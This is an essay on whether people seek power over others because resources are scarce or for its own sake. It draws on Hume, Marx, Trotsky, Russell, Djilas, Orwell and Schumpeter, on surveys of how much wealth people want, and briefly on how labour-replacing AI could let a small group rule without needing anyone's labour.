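# Do people seek power because resources are scarce?

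## What the question asks

Philosophers have long asked why people seek power over one another, and psychologists and economists have more recently taken up the question. One common answer is that goods such as food, land and labour are too scarce to meet everyone's wants, and whoever commands other people gets a larger share. A rival answer is that some people want power over others, or even want others to suffer, whether or not they gain anything else from it. One way to separate the two answers is to imagine that everyone had all the goods they could use, and ask whether anyone would still try to rule or hurt other people.

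The Scottish philosopher David Hume described a world without scarcity in *Of Justice*, part of a book on morals he published in 1751. Nature supplies so much that nobody farms or sails, and people spend their days on music, poetry and conversation. Hume wanted to explain where rules of property come from, and he argued that nobody in this world would invent them. A man whose apple is taken can pick another, so Hume asked why anyone would want property "where there cannot possibly be any injury". He noted that people already treat air this way, and that a dry country with land to spare might have property in water but none in land. He expected every virtue except justice to flourish in his imagined world.

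That phrase holds for theft, but one man could still beat another, or make him kneel, in a meadow full of free fruit. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Hume treats scarcity and human motives separately. He imagines a world where goods are as scarce as ever but everyone cares about a neighbour's interests as much as their own, and property becomes pointless there too. When he retells the poets' golden age, in which the rivers ran with wine and milk, he adds that avarice, ambition and cruelty were unknown, and he counts this as a greater blessing than the free food. The poets therefore changed both nature and people, and it is an open question whether the first change would bring about the second.

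### Power, cruelty and abundance

Overbeck (2010) points out in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power* that no discipline has agreed on what power is. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called it the production of intended effects, which would include effects on things as well as people. The sociologist Max Weber defined it more narrowly, as the probability that a person in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Resource dependence theory, which came out of the study of organisations, holds that A has power over B when A has something B needs and cannot replace.

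If power is defined as holding what others need, then abundance abolishes power by definition, and the question can be answered without any evidence. Keltner, Anderson and Gruenfeld (2003) define power more broadly, as the capacity to change other people's states by providing or withholding resources or by administering punishments. Power to punish could survive abundance, because people who have everything they need can still be hurt.

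Power here means the ability to determine what happens to other people, even against their will. This definition is close to Weber's, and it leaves open whether people seek power because resources are scarce. It excludes control over only one's own life, so a hermit with a well-stocked cabin has a great deal of freedom but no power. The economists Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) make the same distinction in *Who wants Power?*, where they separate influence over other people's outcomes from the general capacity to bring about change.

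In *Cruelty's rewards*, the psychologist Victor Nell usefully defines cruelty as the deliberate infliction of physical or psychological pain on a living creature. It covers a range of states of mind, from the cold interrogator who hurts a prisoner to get an answer to the perpetrator whose excitement mounts with the victim's pain. The definition excludes the pain of battle, where the aim is to make an enemy flee, submit or die, and the pain a surgeon causes. It also excludes much of what makes rulers bad. A ruler whose grain policy accidentally starves a province may do far more harm than a torturer without being cruel in this sense.

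Two narrower terms, sadism and spite, describe the cases most relevant to the question. Sadism is taking pleasure in another's suffering. Spite is accepting a loss to make another person worse off, with no material gain. A man who spends his savings on a lawsuit purely to ruin his brother acts from spite, whether or not he enjoys it.

Material scarcity means there are too few goods, such as food, land, energy or labour, to meet everyone's wants. Abundance means material goods are so cheap that having more of them adds little to anyone's life. This is weaker than the abundance Hume imagined, which satisfies the "most voracious appetites", but it is the only version with any chance of coming true. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the economics of AI that could replace human labour, points out that abundance will be finite however rich the world becomes.

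Whether a finite supply is enough depends partly on what people want. Hunger is satiable, meaning that a finite amount of goods can satisfy it. The wish to own as much land as possible is not, so someone with that wish will still experience scarcity at any level of wealth.

### Wanting something for itself

A person who books a dentist's appointment for a toothache wants it only as a way to treat the tooth, and would cancel if the tooth healed overnight. Philosophers call this an instrumental desire. A football supporter may want the team to win for its own sake, which is an intrinsic desire.

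People want many things both for themselves and for what they bring. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. In this usage, a desire is intrinsic if it is at least partly for the thing itself. A person can therefore want power both for its own sake and for the money it brings, so evidence of one motive does not rule out the other.

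To tell whether someone wants power for its own sake or for a benefit it brings, we can supply the benefit another way and see whether they still want the power. Suppose two people apply for a supervisor's job in a warehouse, one for the pay and the other because she likes telling people what to do. If their employer offered both the same pay rise without the promotion, the first would be content, but the second would still want the job. Abundance would likewise give everyone the material benefits of power without the power itself.

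### Why behaviour rarely reveals the motive

Nobody makes such offers to rulers. In ordinary life, power nearly always brings goods, and goods help people gain power, so the two motives lead to the same behavior.

A king who wants only palaces and a king who wants only to be obeyed may act in much the same way. Both seize the treasury, raise an army and jail their rivals. The first does this to get wealth and keep it, while the second needs the treasury to pay for his army and jails his rivals because they will not obey. Gomez-Martinez and Herz regard this similarity as the main obstacle to measuring the desire for power, and they think it applies to questionnaires as much as to observation. Someone who says on a questionnaire that they would like to be in charge may be thinking of the salary.

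The informative cases are those in which a person must choose between goods and power. A president who turns down a rich retirement to stay in office seems to want the office itself, but he may also fear that his successor will put him on trial, or he may hate taking orders. Hating to take orders is a wish for control over one's own life, and it can drive a person to the top of an organisation even if he has no wish to control the people below.

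Cruelty raises the same difficulty. When torture extracts a confession or frightens a city into submission, we learn little about whether the torturer enjoys it. Torture is better evidence of sadism when it loses a ruler support and gains him nothing, though he may have wrongly expected it to work.

Experiments can remove most of these complications. In one by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 41.4% of participants were willing to pay for power that brought them nothing. But experiments cannot easily reproduce the stakes of ruling a country.

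### What a drive evolved for and what a person wants

Why a species has a drive is a separate question from what a person with that drive wants today. People like sweet food because their ancestors who liked it got more calories. But hardly anyone eats cake for the calories, and people still like sweet food when they have plenty to eat.

A taste for dominance may have a similar history. If ancestors who dominated others won more food and mates, they would have left more descendants. Those descendants could enjoy giving orders even when both are plentiful. Scarcity would then explain why the taste exists, but ending scarcity would not remove it. "People seek power because resources are scarce" can therefore be a claim about the distant past or about someone alive now, and only the second claim predicts that abundance would end the behaviour.

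Nell proposes a history of this kind for cruelty. Hunting is exhausting, and he argues that natural selection kept predators at it by making the prey's terror, cries and blood rewarding in themselves. He suggests that early humans inherited this reward and, from about 1.5 million years ago, could also use deliberate cruelty to gain power, better odds of survival and more sexual partners. People watching a public execution may feel some of the excitement that once accompanied a meal, even though they get no food from it. Nell offers all this as hypotheses, and applying an account of hyenas to torturers requires a large inference, but the logic does not depend on the details being right.

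Evolved drives can have triggers. Nell describes the use of cruelty as sensitive to context, and borrows from the evolutionary psychologist David Buss the idea that such an adaptation might lie dormant for life if a person never meets the conditions that trigger it. If hunger triggers the drive for dominance, abundance could quieten it, even though people who feel the drive want dominance for its own sake. If the trigger is a rival, or a victim who cannot fight back, more food will make no difference. So to predict how people would behave under abundance, we would need to know what triggers a motive as well as whether it is intrinsic.

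### Goods, rank and safety

Material goods can be scarce, and so can rank, a person's place relative to others. Rank is a positional good, which means its value lies in having more of it than other people have, so the total cannot grow. If everyone's income doubled, the richest tenth would still be a tenth of the population.

Rank differs from power, since a celebrated violinist has high rank without commanding anyone. But ruling people is one way of ranking above them, which blurs the line between means and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "realizer desire" for wanting something that would count as an instance of what one wants for itself. A person who wants above all to be superior can want to be obeyed in this way, because being obeyed is part of being superior more than a means to it.

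Unlike being first, safety is something everyone can have at once, in principle. It becomes scarce when people have reason to fear one another. Hume imagines a decent man who falls among ruffians, far from any law, and arms himself with whatever sword or shield he can grab, no matter whose it is. He seeks power over the people around him to stay alive, not to get their goods. Feeding the ruffians would help him only if it made them less dangerous.

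*Post scarcity is bullshit*, a blog post attacking the idea that AI will bring limitless plenty, mixes different kinds of scarcity in its list of five things that can never be abundant: physical space, health and longevity, status, security and energy. Status is scarce by definition. Space and energy are material goods in finite but enormous supply, and they run short only if somebody's wants keep growing. Health is a doubtful entry. One reader objected that keeping a person alive and well takes a steady amount of upkeep, after which "you're done", which would make health a want that can be fully met. Another reader thought the same of security. That seems right for protections like walls, which make their owners safer without endangering the neighbours, but wrong for armies, since an army that could defend a country can usually also invade the next one.

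### Seeking power, keeping it and using it cruelly

Motives can change over a career. An officer might join a coup for the money, cling to office because he fears prison, and order torture to frighten the opposition. Abundance would remove his reason for joining the coup but not his fear of prison. Another man might inherit a throne he never sought and come to like it. Gomez-Martinez and Herz note that a person who values power for itself may hold on to it when the rewards are small or uncertain, and may also use it differently. An answer that is right about why people seek power could therefore be wrong about why they keep it or how they treat the people under them.

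Hume's second thought experiment isolates the last of these. Suppose humans lived among creatures who could reason but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought that humans would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that the only check on what humans did to them would be "our compassion and kindness". How the creatures were treated would depend entirely on what humans happened to want, and if humans wanted nothing from them, the result might be kindness, cruelty or neglect.

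Hume had seen how weak that check could be. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the Indians had made them "throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". But those Europeans wanted land and labour, so their conduct is poor evidence of what the strong do when they already have everything they can use.

### Why advanced AI makes the question practical

Rulers have so far needed at least some of their subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight, which has given their subjects some protection. AI that could do nearly all human work might make goods plentiful but also remove that need. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on how AI could put most decisions in a few hands, compares this to oil states, whose governments depend less on taxing people's incomes and whose political record is mostly poor. It also suggests that mass conscription probably helped democracy, although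 the size of the effect is disputed, and an army of machines would need no conscripts. If a small group seized power using AI that obeys whoever controls it, the group could have all the goods it could use without needing anyone else's labour or loyalty, which would leave everyone else in much the same position as Hume's helpless creatures.

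## The view that power is a means to scarce goods

On one view, a group that already had every good it could use would have little reason to mistreat anyone, because people rule others to take what they own or to live off what they produce. Much cruelty, on this view, also serves a practical purpose. An overseer whips a slave to get more cotton picked, and would stop if a machine picked it for less. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, has argued that most cruelty in history had practical motives of this sort.

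### From shortage to rulers

Hume argued that property would lapse in extreme scarcity, just as it would be pointless amid plenty. If a society ran so short of necessities that no amount of thrift or work could keep most people alive, self-preservation would be a stronger motive than respect for property. Survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever might save them, no matter who owned it, and he doubted that anyone would call it a crime to divide bread equally by force in a famine. In his view, property is useful only between these extremes, where nature gives little freely but work can produce a great deal.

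He also thought that power rests partly on property. Arguing against the levellers, who wanted to share out property equally, he warned that perfectly equal possessions "must reduce all power nearly to a level, as well as property". A landowner can order labourers about because they need his wages. If food were free and plentiful, they could ignore him, so plenty would remove one means of ruling people as well as a reason for doing it.

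Hume was explaining rules of property. The claim that people seek power for the sake of goods goes further, and Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels made it in *The German Ideology*, a manuscript they began in 1845. They adopted the economists' description of property as "the power of disposing of the labour-power of others", and found its earliest form in the family, where wife and children worked for the husband. They argued that as work became more specialised, some people did the labour while others enjoyed the products. On this account, a ruling class is a group of people who live off other people's work.

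Marx and Engels argued that a revolution could end this only with a great increase in productive power. Without one, it would only spread poverty to everyone, and people would go back to struggling for necessities, with "all the old filthy business" that goes with it. For example, if villagers drive out their landlord but the harvest still feeds only ten of the twelve families, they have good reason to fight over the grain, and whoever wins can become the new landlord.

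The argument gives a reason to expect rulers to return under scarcity, but it does not show that plenty would be enough to prevent this. Marx and Engels thought a revolution would also have to abolish private property and stop tying each person to one occupation.

Leon Trotsky came closer to claiming that plenty would be enough. After leading the Red Army in the Russian civil war and losing the struggle for power to Stalin, he wrote *The Revolution Betrayed* in exile in 1936 to explain why a workers' revolution had produced a dictatorship. In a part of the book called *The Dual Character of the Workers' State*, he quoted the warning about general want and applied it to Russia. He expected that once goods were continually abundant and work was no longer a burden, sharing out the goods would need no control "except that of education, habit and social opinion". He compared this to a well-off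 family or a decent boarding house, where nobody has to control how much each person eats. He wrote that the gendarme would restrain mankind only until mankind had mastered nature.

Trotsky explained the dictatorship itself with the analogy of a shop. When the shop has enough goods, customers come whenever they like, but when goods run short they have to queue. If the queue gets very long, someone has to appoint a policeman to keep order, and the policeman ends up deciding who gets something and who waits. He takes a share for himself, since, as Trotsky observed, people who distribute wealth never leave themselves out. To protect his privileges, he cannot let the customers inspect his work or his income. By this stage the bureaucracy has grown beyond the job that the shortage created, and Trotsky called it "an independent factor".

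Trotsky's account of how a shortage leads to a dictatorship is persuasive because it relies only on ordinary selfishness and the need to keep order. It doesn't require anyone to love power at the outset.

However, a policeman who benefits from the queue has a reason to keep it going, and he might not leave when the shop is restocked. Trotsky himself doubted that the Soviet bureaucracy would give up its position peacefully. Milovan Djilas, a Yugoslav communist who broke with his party, later objected that such officials want power for its own sake.

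Power can also help create the shortages that are supposed to explain it. Trotsky noted that peasants slaughtered their cattle in huge numbers when the state collectivised the herds, and that conflicts over the scarce milk followed.

### Why a little growth may make things worse

Trotsky also had to explain why repression increased as production grew. Between 1917 and 1921, during civil war and foreign intervention, Bolshevik party members argued openly about the most important questions. By 1936 the country had industrialised, but the party would expel anyone who demanded the congress that its own constitution required. If shortage alone sustained repression, it should have eased.

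He answered that when everyone is poor, officials can take little for themselves. A somewhat richer economy can make a minority comfortable, and the Soviet state used the prospect of joining that minority to push everyone else to work harder. The officials who ran this system also took a share. Privilege would therefore grow with production at first, and shrink only once there was enough for everybody.

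Trotsky never said how much would be enough, and he recognised that the amount rises as technology improves. Marx's contemporaries knew nothing of cars or radios, but Trotsky could not imagine socialism unless everyone could enjoy them. As long as only a minority could own even a modest Ford, he expected the state to survive as the guardian of inequality. This makes his theory hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a prosperous dictatorship is not yet prosperous enough.

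Biologists who study animal behaviour have a similar theory, in which conflict is greatest somewhere between poverty and plenty. In 1964 the ornithologist Jerram Brown proposed that an animal should defend a resource only if it gains more from keeping rivals out than it loses in energy and injuries, an idea known as economic defensibility. If food is sparse and scattered, a bird would use more energy patrolling than it gained. If food is so plentiful that intruders take nothing the bird would have eaten, driving them off is wasted effort. Defence is most worthwhile between these extremes, where food is limited, concentrated in one place and reliable from year to year.

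In 1978, the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied this reasoning to people. The Owens Valley Paiute of eastern California had dense, dependable plant foods and defended territories, while the Western Shoshone, whose foods were sparser and less predictable, generally did not.

Hierarchy can develop when some people defend a resource that others can't easily find elsewhere. If one family holds the only good fishing spot on a river, its neighbours have to accept its terms or leave. Neighbours who dislike taking orders could fish somewhere else if there were good spots all along the bank.

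A resource concentrated in one place can give someone power even when it is plentiful. If a valley's only spring supplied more water than the inhabitants could use, a man who fenced it off would still control everyone in the valley. But if he seeks power only for goods, he gains from the fence only when his neighbours have something he wants, such as their labour. Plenty of water would not stop him if he lacked field hands, so abundance would end his motive only if it included everything that other people could give him.

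### Values formed in childhood

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed a psychological version of the view in the 1970s, in work that led to his book *The Silent Revolution* (1977). His scarcity hypothesis is that people most value whatever is in relatively short supply, such as food when they are hungry. He expected people who felt materially secure to give less priority to economic and physical safety, and more to belonging, self-expression and having a say in decisions.

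He paired this with the hypothesis that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions in which they grew up and change little in adulthood. A woman who went hungry as a child in the 1930s might still hoard tins at seventy, even with money in the bank. If both hypotheses are right, a society's values change mainly because older people die and younger ones replace them, so they lag a generation or more behind its wealth. Surveys that track values as countries grow richer can test this.

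If Inglehart's theory is right and abundance arrived this year, a sixty-year-old ruler would still have the values he formed in a world of scarcity. Nobody who had lived entirely in abundance would turn sixty for another sixty years. Someone who accepts the theory can therefore expect the first rulers in a world of plenty to behave much like earlier ones, and still believe that scarcity shaped them.

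If people value most what is in short supply, as the scarcity hypothesis holds, then cheap food and housing should make them care more about whatever is still scarce. Inglehart thought this would be something like self-expression, but the hypothesis applies equally to high rank, which is always scarce. Abundance could therefore make people seek rank more, which does not help the view. Inglehart needed further assumptions about human needs to predict that people would turn to self-expression instead.

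### What the view predicts under abundance

Seeking power takes effort and is often dangerous. If power is only a means to goods, a person should seek it when the goods it would bring are worth more to him than the effort and danger. When goods are abundant, extra goods are worth very little, but plotting a coup is about as dangerous as before, so at some level of wealth it is no longer worth the risk. If this view is right, well-supplied people will stop trying to rule one another, and nobody will use cruelty to extract land or labour.

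Even if people seek power only to get scarce goods, a ruler who needs nothing from his subjects would not necessarily be kind to them, since he has no reason to feed them. He might also keep power he already had if he gave up nothing by keeping it.

Goods are plausibly one reason people want power, and machines might one day make goods very cheap. But the prediction also assumes that people's wants can be satisfied. Someone with unlimited wants would keep seeking power however rich he became. The earlier Soviet example gives some reason to doubt that wants can be satisfied, because Trotsky's idea of a decent life had grown to include a car within a few generations of Marx.

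### Whether wants grow with wealth

Marx and Engels themselves gave an early version of the objection. They wrote that satisfying a first need leads to new needs, and called this "the first historical act". Economics textbooks often go further and teach that everyone's wants are unlimited. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the psychologist Paul Bain complains that they support this claim with anecdotes, such as one about a car owner who soon wants a better car.

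Bain and his colleague Renata Bongiorno published a survey on the question in 2022. They asked almost 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money it would take, ignoring any practical difficulty in getting it. Bain (2022) explained in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that respondents chose among hypothetical lotteries, with prizes rising tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion. Every lottery gave the same chance of winning, so a person with unlimited wants had every reason to pick the largest prize.

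Fewer than a quarter of people chose $100 billion, and most thought $10 million or less would buy their ideal life. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* reports that this was the majority answer in 86% of the countries, and that people with unlimited wants were more often young and urban. The share choosing $100 billion ranged from 8% in one country to 39% in another, according to Property Chronicle's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022). Culture may therefore affect how much people want, and a figure for one country may not apply to another.

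Most people's wants may be finite and still far exceed what the world can now supply. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* repeats the researchers' calculation that $1 million gives a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78 only $25,000 a year. But giving $10 million to each of the world's eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, roughly seven centuries of world output at the present rate of about $110 trillion a year.

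People also probably pictured spending the prize in today's world, where $10 million buys a great deal of other people's time. A winner could hire a cook and a gardener. If everyone had $10 million, few people would take either job, so part of that ideal life depends on others being poorer. Machines that cooked and gardened well could replace these workers for people who want only the meals and the garden, but not for people who enjoy having servants.

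The survey also measured what people thought they would want, before they had the money. Someone who thinks $10 million would be enough might change her mind after five years among neighbours with $50 million. Testing this requires data on what people want as their incomes rise.

The economists who responded to the survey pointed Bain to work of this kind by Richard Easterlin and colleagues. Easterlin used a large American survey from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods they wanted and which they had. The list included a vacation home, a second car and nice clothes. He concluded that wants rise in step with income, so people keep wanting about two more of the goods than they own.

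In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalyzed the same data using answers from all 11,865 participants. They say Easterlin's analyses relied on selected groups, such as people of a certain age in a certain year, and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income even though participants had reported their income. In the full data, about a third of people had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average.

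Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want. This seems right, because anyone who owned all ten would count as fully satisfied, even if she also wanted a yacht. Bain replies that nobody criticized Easterlin for the short list, and that he and Bongiorno also looked at broader questions in the survey. Only about half of the participants wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. He also reports that a journal editor, an economist, rejected the article and remarked that very few economists believe wants are literally unlimited. All of this comes from Bain, who was a party to the dispute.

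Bain found that the share of Americans who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, when the country was getting richer. This fits less well with the idea that plenty satisfies people. He links the increase to the free-market policies of those years, which left people with fewer public services and more need to rely on themselves. If he is right, people wanted more money because they felt less secure, and a higher average income would not have reassured them.

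Studies of happiness approach satiation from another direction. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries, and found no income beyond which well-being stopped rising. Well-being rose roughly in line with the logarithm of income:

W = a + b ln(y)

Here W is well-being, y is income, and a and b are constants. Doubling income adds about 0.69b to well-being, whatever the starting income. A fixed sum adds less as income rises. An extra $10,000 adds about eighty times as much for a person on $20,000 a year as for a person on $2 million.

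If people seek power for the well-being that goods bring, this relationship implies that abundance would discourage petty extortion more than attempts to seize a whole economy. A millionaire would have little reason to take a bribe of $10,000, but a conquest that doubled his fortune would add as much to his well-being as doubling a smaller fortune would have. This inference is loose because Stevenson and Wolfers measured how satisfied people were, which may differ from what they would fight for. Their data also cannot show how people would feel at levels of wealth that no country has reached.

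Any new wants that money creates don't seem to cancel out its benefit either. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a major prize draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won, and the difference lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading.

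Together, the studies make it likely that many people's wants for goods have a limit, or at least weaken at high levels of wealth. But rulers are not a random sample of the population. People with unlimited wants have more reason than others to compete to become dictator, and only one of them has to succeed. The answers in the 33-country survey that suggest unlimited wants are also hard to interpret. A prize of $100 billion would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time, so some people who chose it may have wanted endless goods, while others may have wanted to be first or to have the influence that such a fortune buys.

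## The view that power is wanted for itself

Bertrand Russell agreed that people's appetite for goods has a limit, but he drew a gloomier conclusion. In *Power*, Russell (1938) argued that a modest income can fully satisfy the desire for commodities, and that orthodox economists and Marx were wrong to treat economic self-interest as the main motive in social life. Once people are fairly comfortable, he wrote, "both individuals and communities will pursue power rather than wealth". If they keep accumulating money, they want it for the power it brings, such as influence over a legislature, rather than for more comfort.

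If Russell was right, abundance would not stop people from trying to rule one another. It might give them more time to try, because they would no longer have to earn a living.

### Power as a means and as an end

In a passage that Gomez-Martinez and Herz quote, Russell distinguishes politicians who go into politics to get certain laws passed from those who want personal success and adopt whatever programme seems most likely to bring it. Napoleon, as Russell describes him, was the second kind. He served the French Revolution because it gave him an opening, and in his youth he had considered fighting for Corsica against France.

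Changing sides is weak evidence that a politician wants power for itself, though, because one who only wants a large salary will also adopt whatever programme wins. Lenin is harder to explain by a desire for goods, since Russell says he cared little for luxury or ease. But Lenin also believed that he was serving a cause much larger than himself, so he may have wanted power for the sake of the revolution. To show that a ruler wants power for itself, we would have to rule out both greed and conviction, and Russell's sketches of great men don't do this.

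The people in Russell's other three examples all wanted something beyond comfort, but only Xerxes was trying to rule anyone. He had plenty of food and wives when he set out to conquer Athens. Newton wrote the *Principia* after a fellowship at Trinity had made him comfortable for life. An imaginary Mrs A, whose husband's business is doing well, wants to be better dressed than Mrs B. Russell knew that power and glory differ, but he treated them as one motive because the easiest way to get glory is usually to get power. That may not hold in a world of plenty, where people who want glory could pursue it in other ways, such as writing novels.

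Russell also counted wealth as a form of power, along with armies and influence over opinion. This makes his theory hard to test, because a merchant who spends his life getting rich is then pursuing power by definition. Samuel Brittan, who wrote a preface for the 2004 edition of Russell's book, points out that economists can always save the economic theory in a similar way, by counting world domination among the things that gave Hitler satisfaction. Brittan thought the desire for power might still be the main motive in social life, but that Russell had not proved it.

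Russell recognised motives other than the desire for power. He thought Roman generals in the last century of the Republic were mainly after cash, and that organised greed had played a very large part in the world's wars. Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, later tested his claim about comfort and power in the laboratory, where they could control what people stood to gain.

### Who ends up in power

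Russell's best argument concerns rulers more than people in general. He thought love of power was very unevenly spread, and that love of ease, love of pleasure and timidity held most people back from seeking it. Many would rather follow a leader than take on a job they feel unfit for. But where birth does not decide who rules, the people who most want power are the most likely to get it.

Even a rare taste for power could become common at the top if promotion favors people who have it. Suppose one person in a hundred wants power for itself, and such people are three times as likely as others to get each promotion. The odds that a person wants power for itself start at 1 to 99 and triple with each promotion. After five promotions they are 243 to 99, so about 71% of the people at that level want power for itself. These figures are invented, but even a modest advantage can have this effect if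 it repeats at every promotion.

The advantage might be smaller than this, or absent. Colleagues may distrust an obviously ambitious man and promote somebody else. Wanting a lot of money could also help people climb, and then the top would fill up with greedy people as well. Russell himself says that cruel treatment makes frightened people try to escape notice, while bolder ones look for positions in which they can inflict cruelty "rather than suffer" it. Some of the bolder ones may be looking for safety.

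### Officials who would not give up power

Trotsky's policeman got his power because goods were short. Milovan Djilas thought this explanation underestimated how much the policeman wanted power for itself. Djilas had fought in Tito's partisan army and held high office in communist Yugoslavia. He became a dissident in 1954 and spent most of 1956 to 1966 in prison, according to *Unutrašnji emigrant* (Stanić, 2014). His best-known book came out in 1957, so he wrote it as a former insider with good reason to be bitter.

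In *The New Class*, Djilas says that communist leaders came to want power for itself in stages. The revolutionaries needed power to win a civil war, and Stalin's generation needed it to build industry. By the 1950s they had built much of the industry, and few of them still took the ideology seriously. Djilas thought they could sacrifice ideas, moral principles and even some of their property, but not power. John Stuart Mill had described a similar change in people who begin by wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting the money itself. If the desire for power can change in the same way, a ruler who first sought power because of scarcity might keep wanting it after the scarcity had gone.

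However, Djilas also says that officials held on to power to protect their privileges: "He who grabs power grabs privileges." He cites figures for 1935 that put a Soviet worker's average pay at 1,800 rubles a year and a district party secretary's pay and allowances at 45,000. A Soviet official who lost his post also lost his house and car, whereas a capitalist who loses an election keeps his factory. Because Soviet officials couldn't give up power and keep the goods, their behaviour can't show which they cared about more.

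Djilas's most interesting evidence is the collectivisation of farming, which he says made no economic sense. Decades later, Soviet harvests per acre were no better than under the tsars, and there were still fewer livestock than before the revolution. He argues that the leaders went ahead because independent peasants were a threat to them. Collectivisation made the country poorer, but it may not have made the rulers poorer, so it doesn't clearly show that they chose power over goods. A ruler who takes 10% of a harvest of 100 tons gets 10 tons. If collectivisation cuts the harvest to 80 tons but lets him take 20%, he gets 16 tons and is also safer. Yugoslavia's leaders gave up collectivisation when peasants resisted and falling production began to endanger the regime, which suggests that they were willing to loosen their control when keeping it threatened their survival.

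Djilas says that Stalin's successors gave up his purges because they had grown tired of them and wanted to live quietly, and because the terror had begun to threaten their own ranks. They kept their monopoly of power. These men, at least, seem to have used cruelty as a means to an end, even if they wanted power for itself.

### Orwell's question and O'Brien's answer

Russell wrote in his autobiography that *Power* "fell rather flat", although the American writer James Burnham popularised part of its argument. Burnham thought that politics was only a struggle for power, and that revolutionaries who talked about equality or brotherhood were covering up the ambitions of a new ruling class, whether they knew it or not.

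In his 1946 essay *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, George Orwell pointed out that Burnham had expected Germany to win the war, and to leave the Soviet Union alone until it had beaten Britain. These mistakes show that Burnham was bad at predicting who would win, but he could still have been right about what they wanted. Orwell's more serious complaint was that Burnham never asks why people want power, and treats the desire as a natural instinct like hunger. Orwell argued that in Machiavelli's time most people had to do exhausting work so that a few could be free of it, but that machines had since removed that need. He asked why the desire for naked power should become a major motive just when it was no longer necessary for some people to dominate others.

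Orwell plainly thought that some rulers wanted power for itself, which supports part of this view. But he also thought that the desire needed a historical explanation, and that Burnham was not justified in assuming it would last forever.

Orwell gave the view its most famous statement in *1984*, where the interrogator O'Brien tells his prisoner that the ruling Party seeks power "entirely for its own sake" and has no interest in the good of others. O'Brien adds that the Nazis and the Russian Communists came close to the Party in their methods but lacked the courage to recognise their own motives. Burnham had made a similar claim about revolutionaries. Anyone who accepts this claim can learn little from what rulers say, because a ruler who denies wanting power for itself will look like a hypocrite.

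The same novel contains a forbidden book about how the Party's world works, and its argument is harder to classify. It says that machines could have ended hunger and drudgery within a few generations, and that this would have destroyed the ruling class. If everyone had a comfortable house and enough to eat, wealth would no longer make anyone seem superior. People with leisure and security would also learn to think and realise they didn't need their rulers. The three great states therefore fight an endless war to use up what their factories produce. Even the Party's inner circle lives quite austerely, though its few small luxuries set it apart in a poor country.

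This passage supports both sides. The rulers give up goods to keep their rank and power, so goods can't be what they ultimately want. But they have to make this sacrifice because general plenty would bring them down, so hierarchy does depend on scarcity. The danger would be that people who already have power prevent abundance or keep it from everyone else. The hero stops reading the book just before it explains why the Party wants power.

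Orwell made up the Party and could give it any motive he liked, so the novel is not evidence about real rulers. It shows at most that such a government is imaginable. It is useful mainly because O'Brien states so clearly what some people suspect of actual dictators.

### Expansion without an object

The economist Joseph Schumpeter had offered an answer to Orwell's question almost thirty years earlier. In *The Sociology of Imperialism* (1918), he defined imperialism as a state's "object-less disposition" to expand by force without any set limit. He thought that countless wars, perhaps most, had been fought "without sufficient reason". An imperialist state always gives a reason for attacking, such as a province it wants or an insult, but once it has the province it looks for another reason.

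Schumpeter thought this disposition had once been useful. Some peoples lived in places where they had to fight or perish, so they developed warlike habits and a class of professional warriors. Later the danger passed, but the warriors were still in charge and still knew only how to fight. He called imperialism an atavism, a survival from an earlier way of life.

In Schumpeter's account, hardship created a desire for conquest that persisted after the hardship ended. Unlike an evolved taste for dominance, this desire survives mostly in customs and social classes, which can disappear in a few generations. In an extract published as *Capitalism Will (Eventually) Displace Imperialism*, he predicted that they would. He reasoned that business trains people to count costs, which weakens impulses that no longer serve a purpose. Competition also uses up the energy that people once put into war.

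Schumpeter's prediction did badly over the next thirty years, when Germany and Japan, both industrial countries, fought enormous wars of conquest. He had partly hedged it by saying that every war tends to revive the old disposition. His evidence was also selective. He praised the United States for leaving Mexico unconquered, but it had taken about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s. Schlesinger (1970) objected that Schumpeter had overlooked that modern wars might produce a new warrior class. If they do, the taste for conquest can renew itself and may take a very long time to die out.

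Conclusions about states are also hard to apply to people. A war that brings a country nothing may still bring its generals promotion and its arms makers a fortune. Schumpeter knew this, and listed such people among the supporters of imperialism. The people who order an expansion that has no purpose for the state may therefore have ordinary reasons for it, such as money or promotion.

Schumpeter's argument about free trade does help to separate the motives. As Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* explains, he held that under complete free trade no country has an economic reason to control foreign territory, because it can buy what the territory produces. A government that conquers a wheat-growing neighbour when it could cheaply buy the wheat must have another motive. It might want to rule, but it might also fear that the neighbour will one day stop selling. The same article objects that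 Schumpeter's definition of imperialism is so narrow that it explains very little of the expansion under capitalism.

### Scoring stories and speeches

Psychologists have tried to measure the desire for power. The American psychologist David McClelland thought people were poor judges of their own motives, so he preferred to study what they imagined. In his method, people write a short story about an ambiguous picture, such as one of two men talking in an office. Trained coders then count the passages in which a character tries to affect other people.

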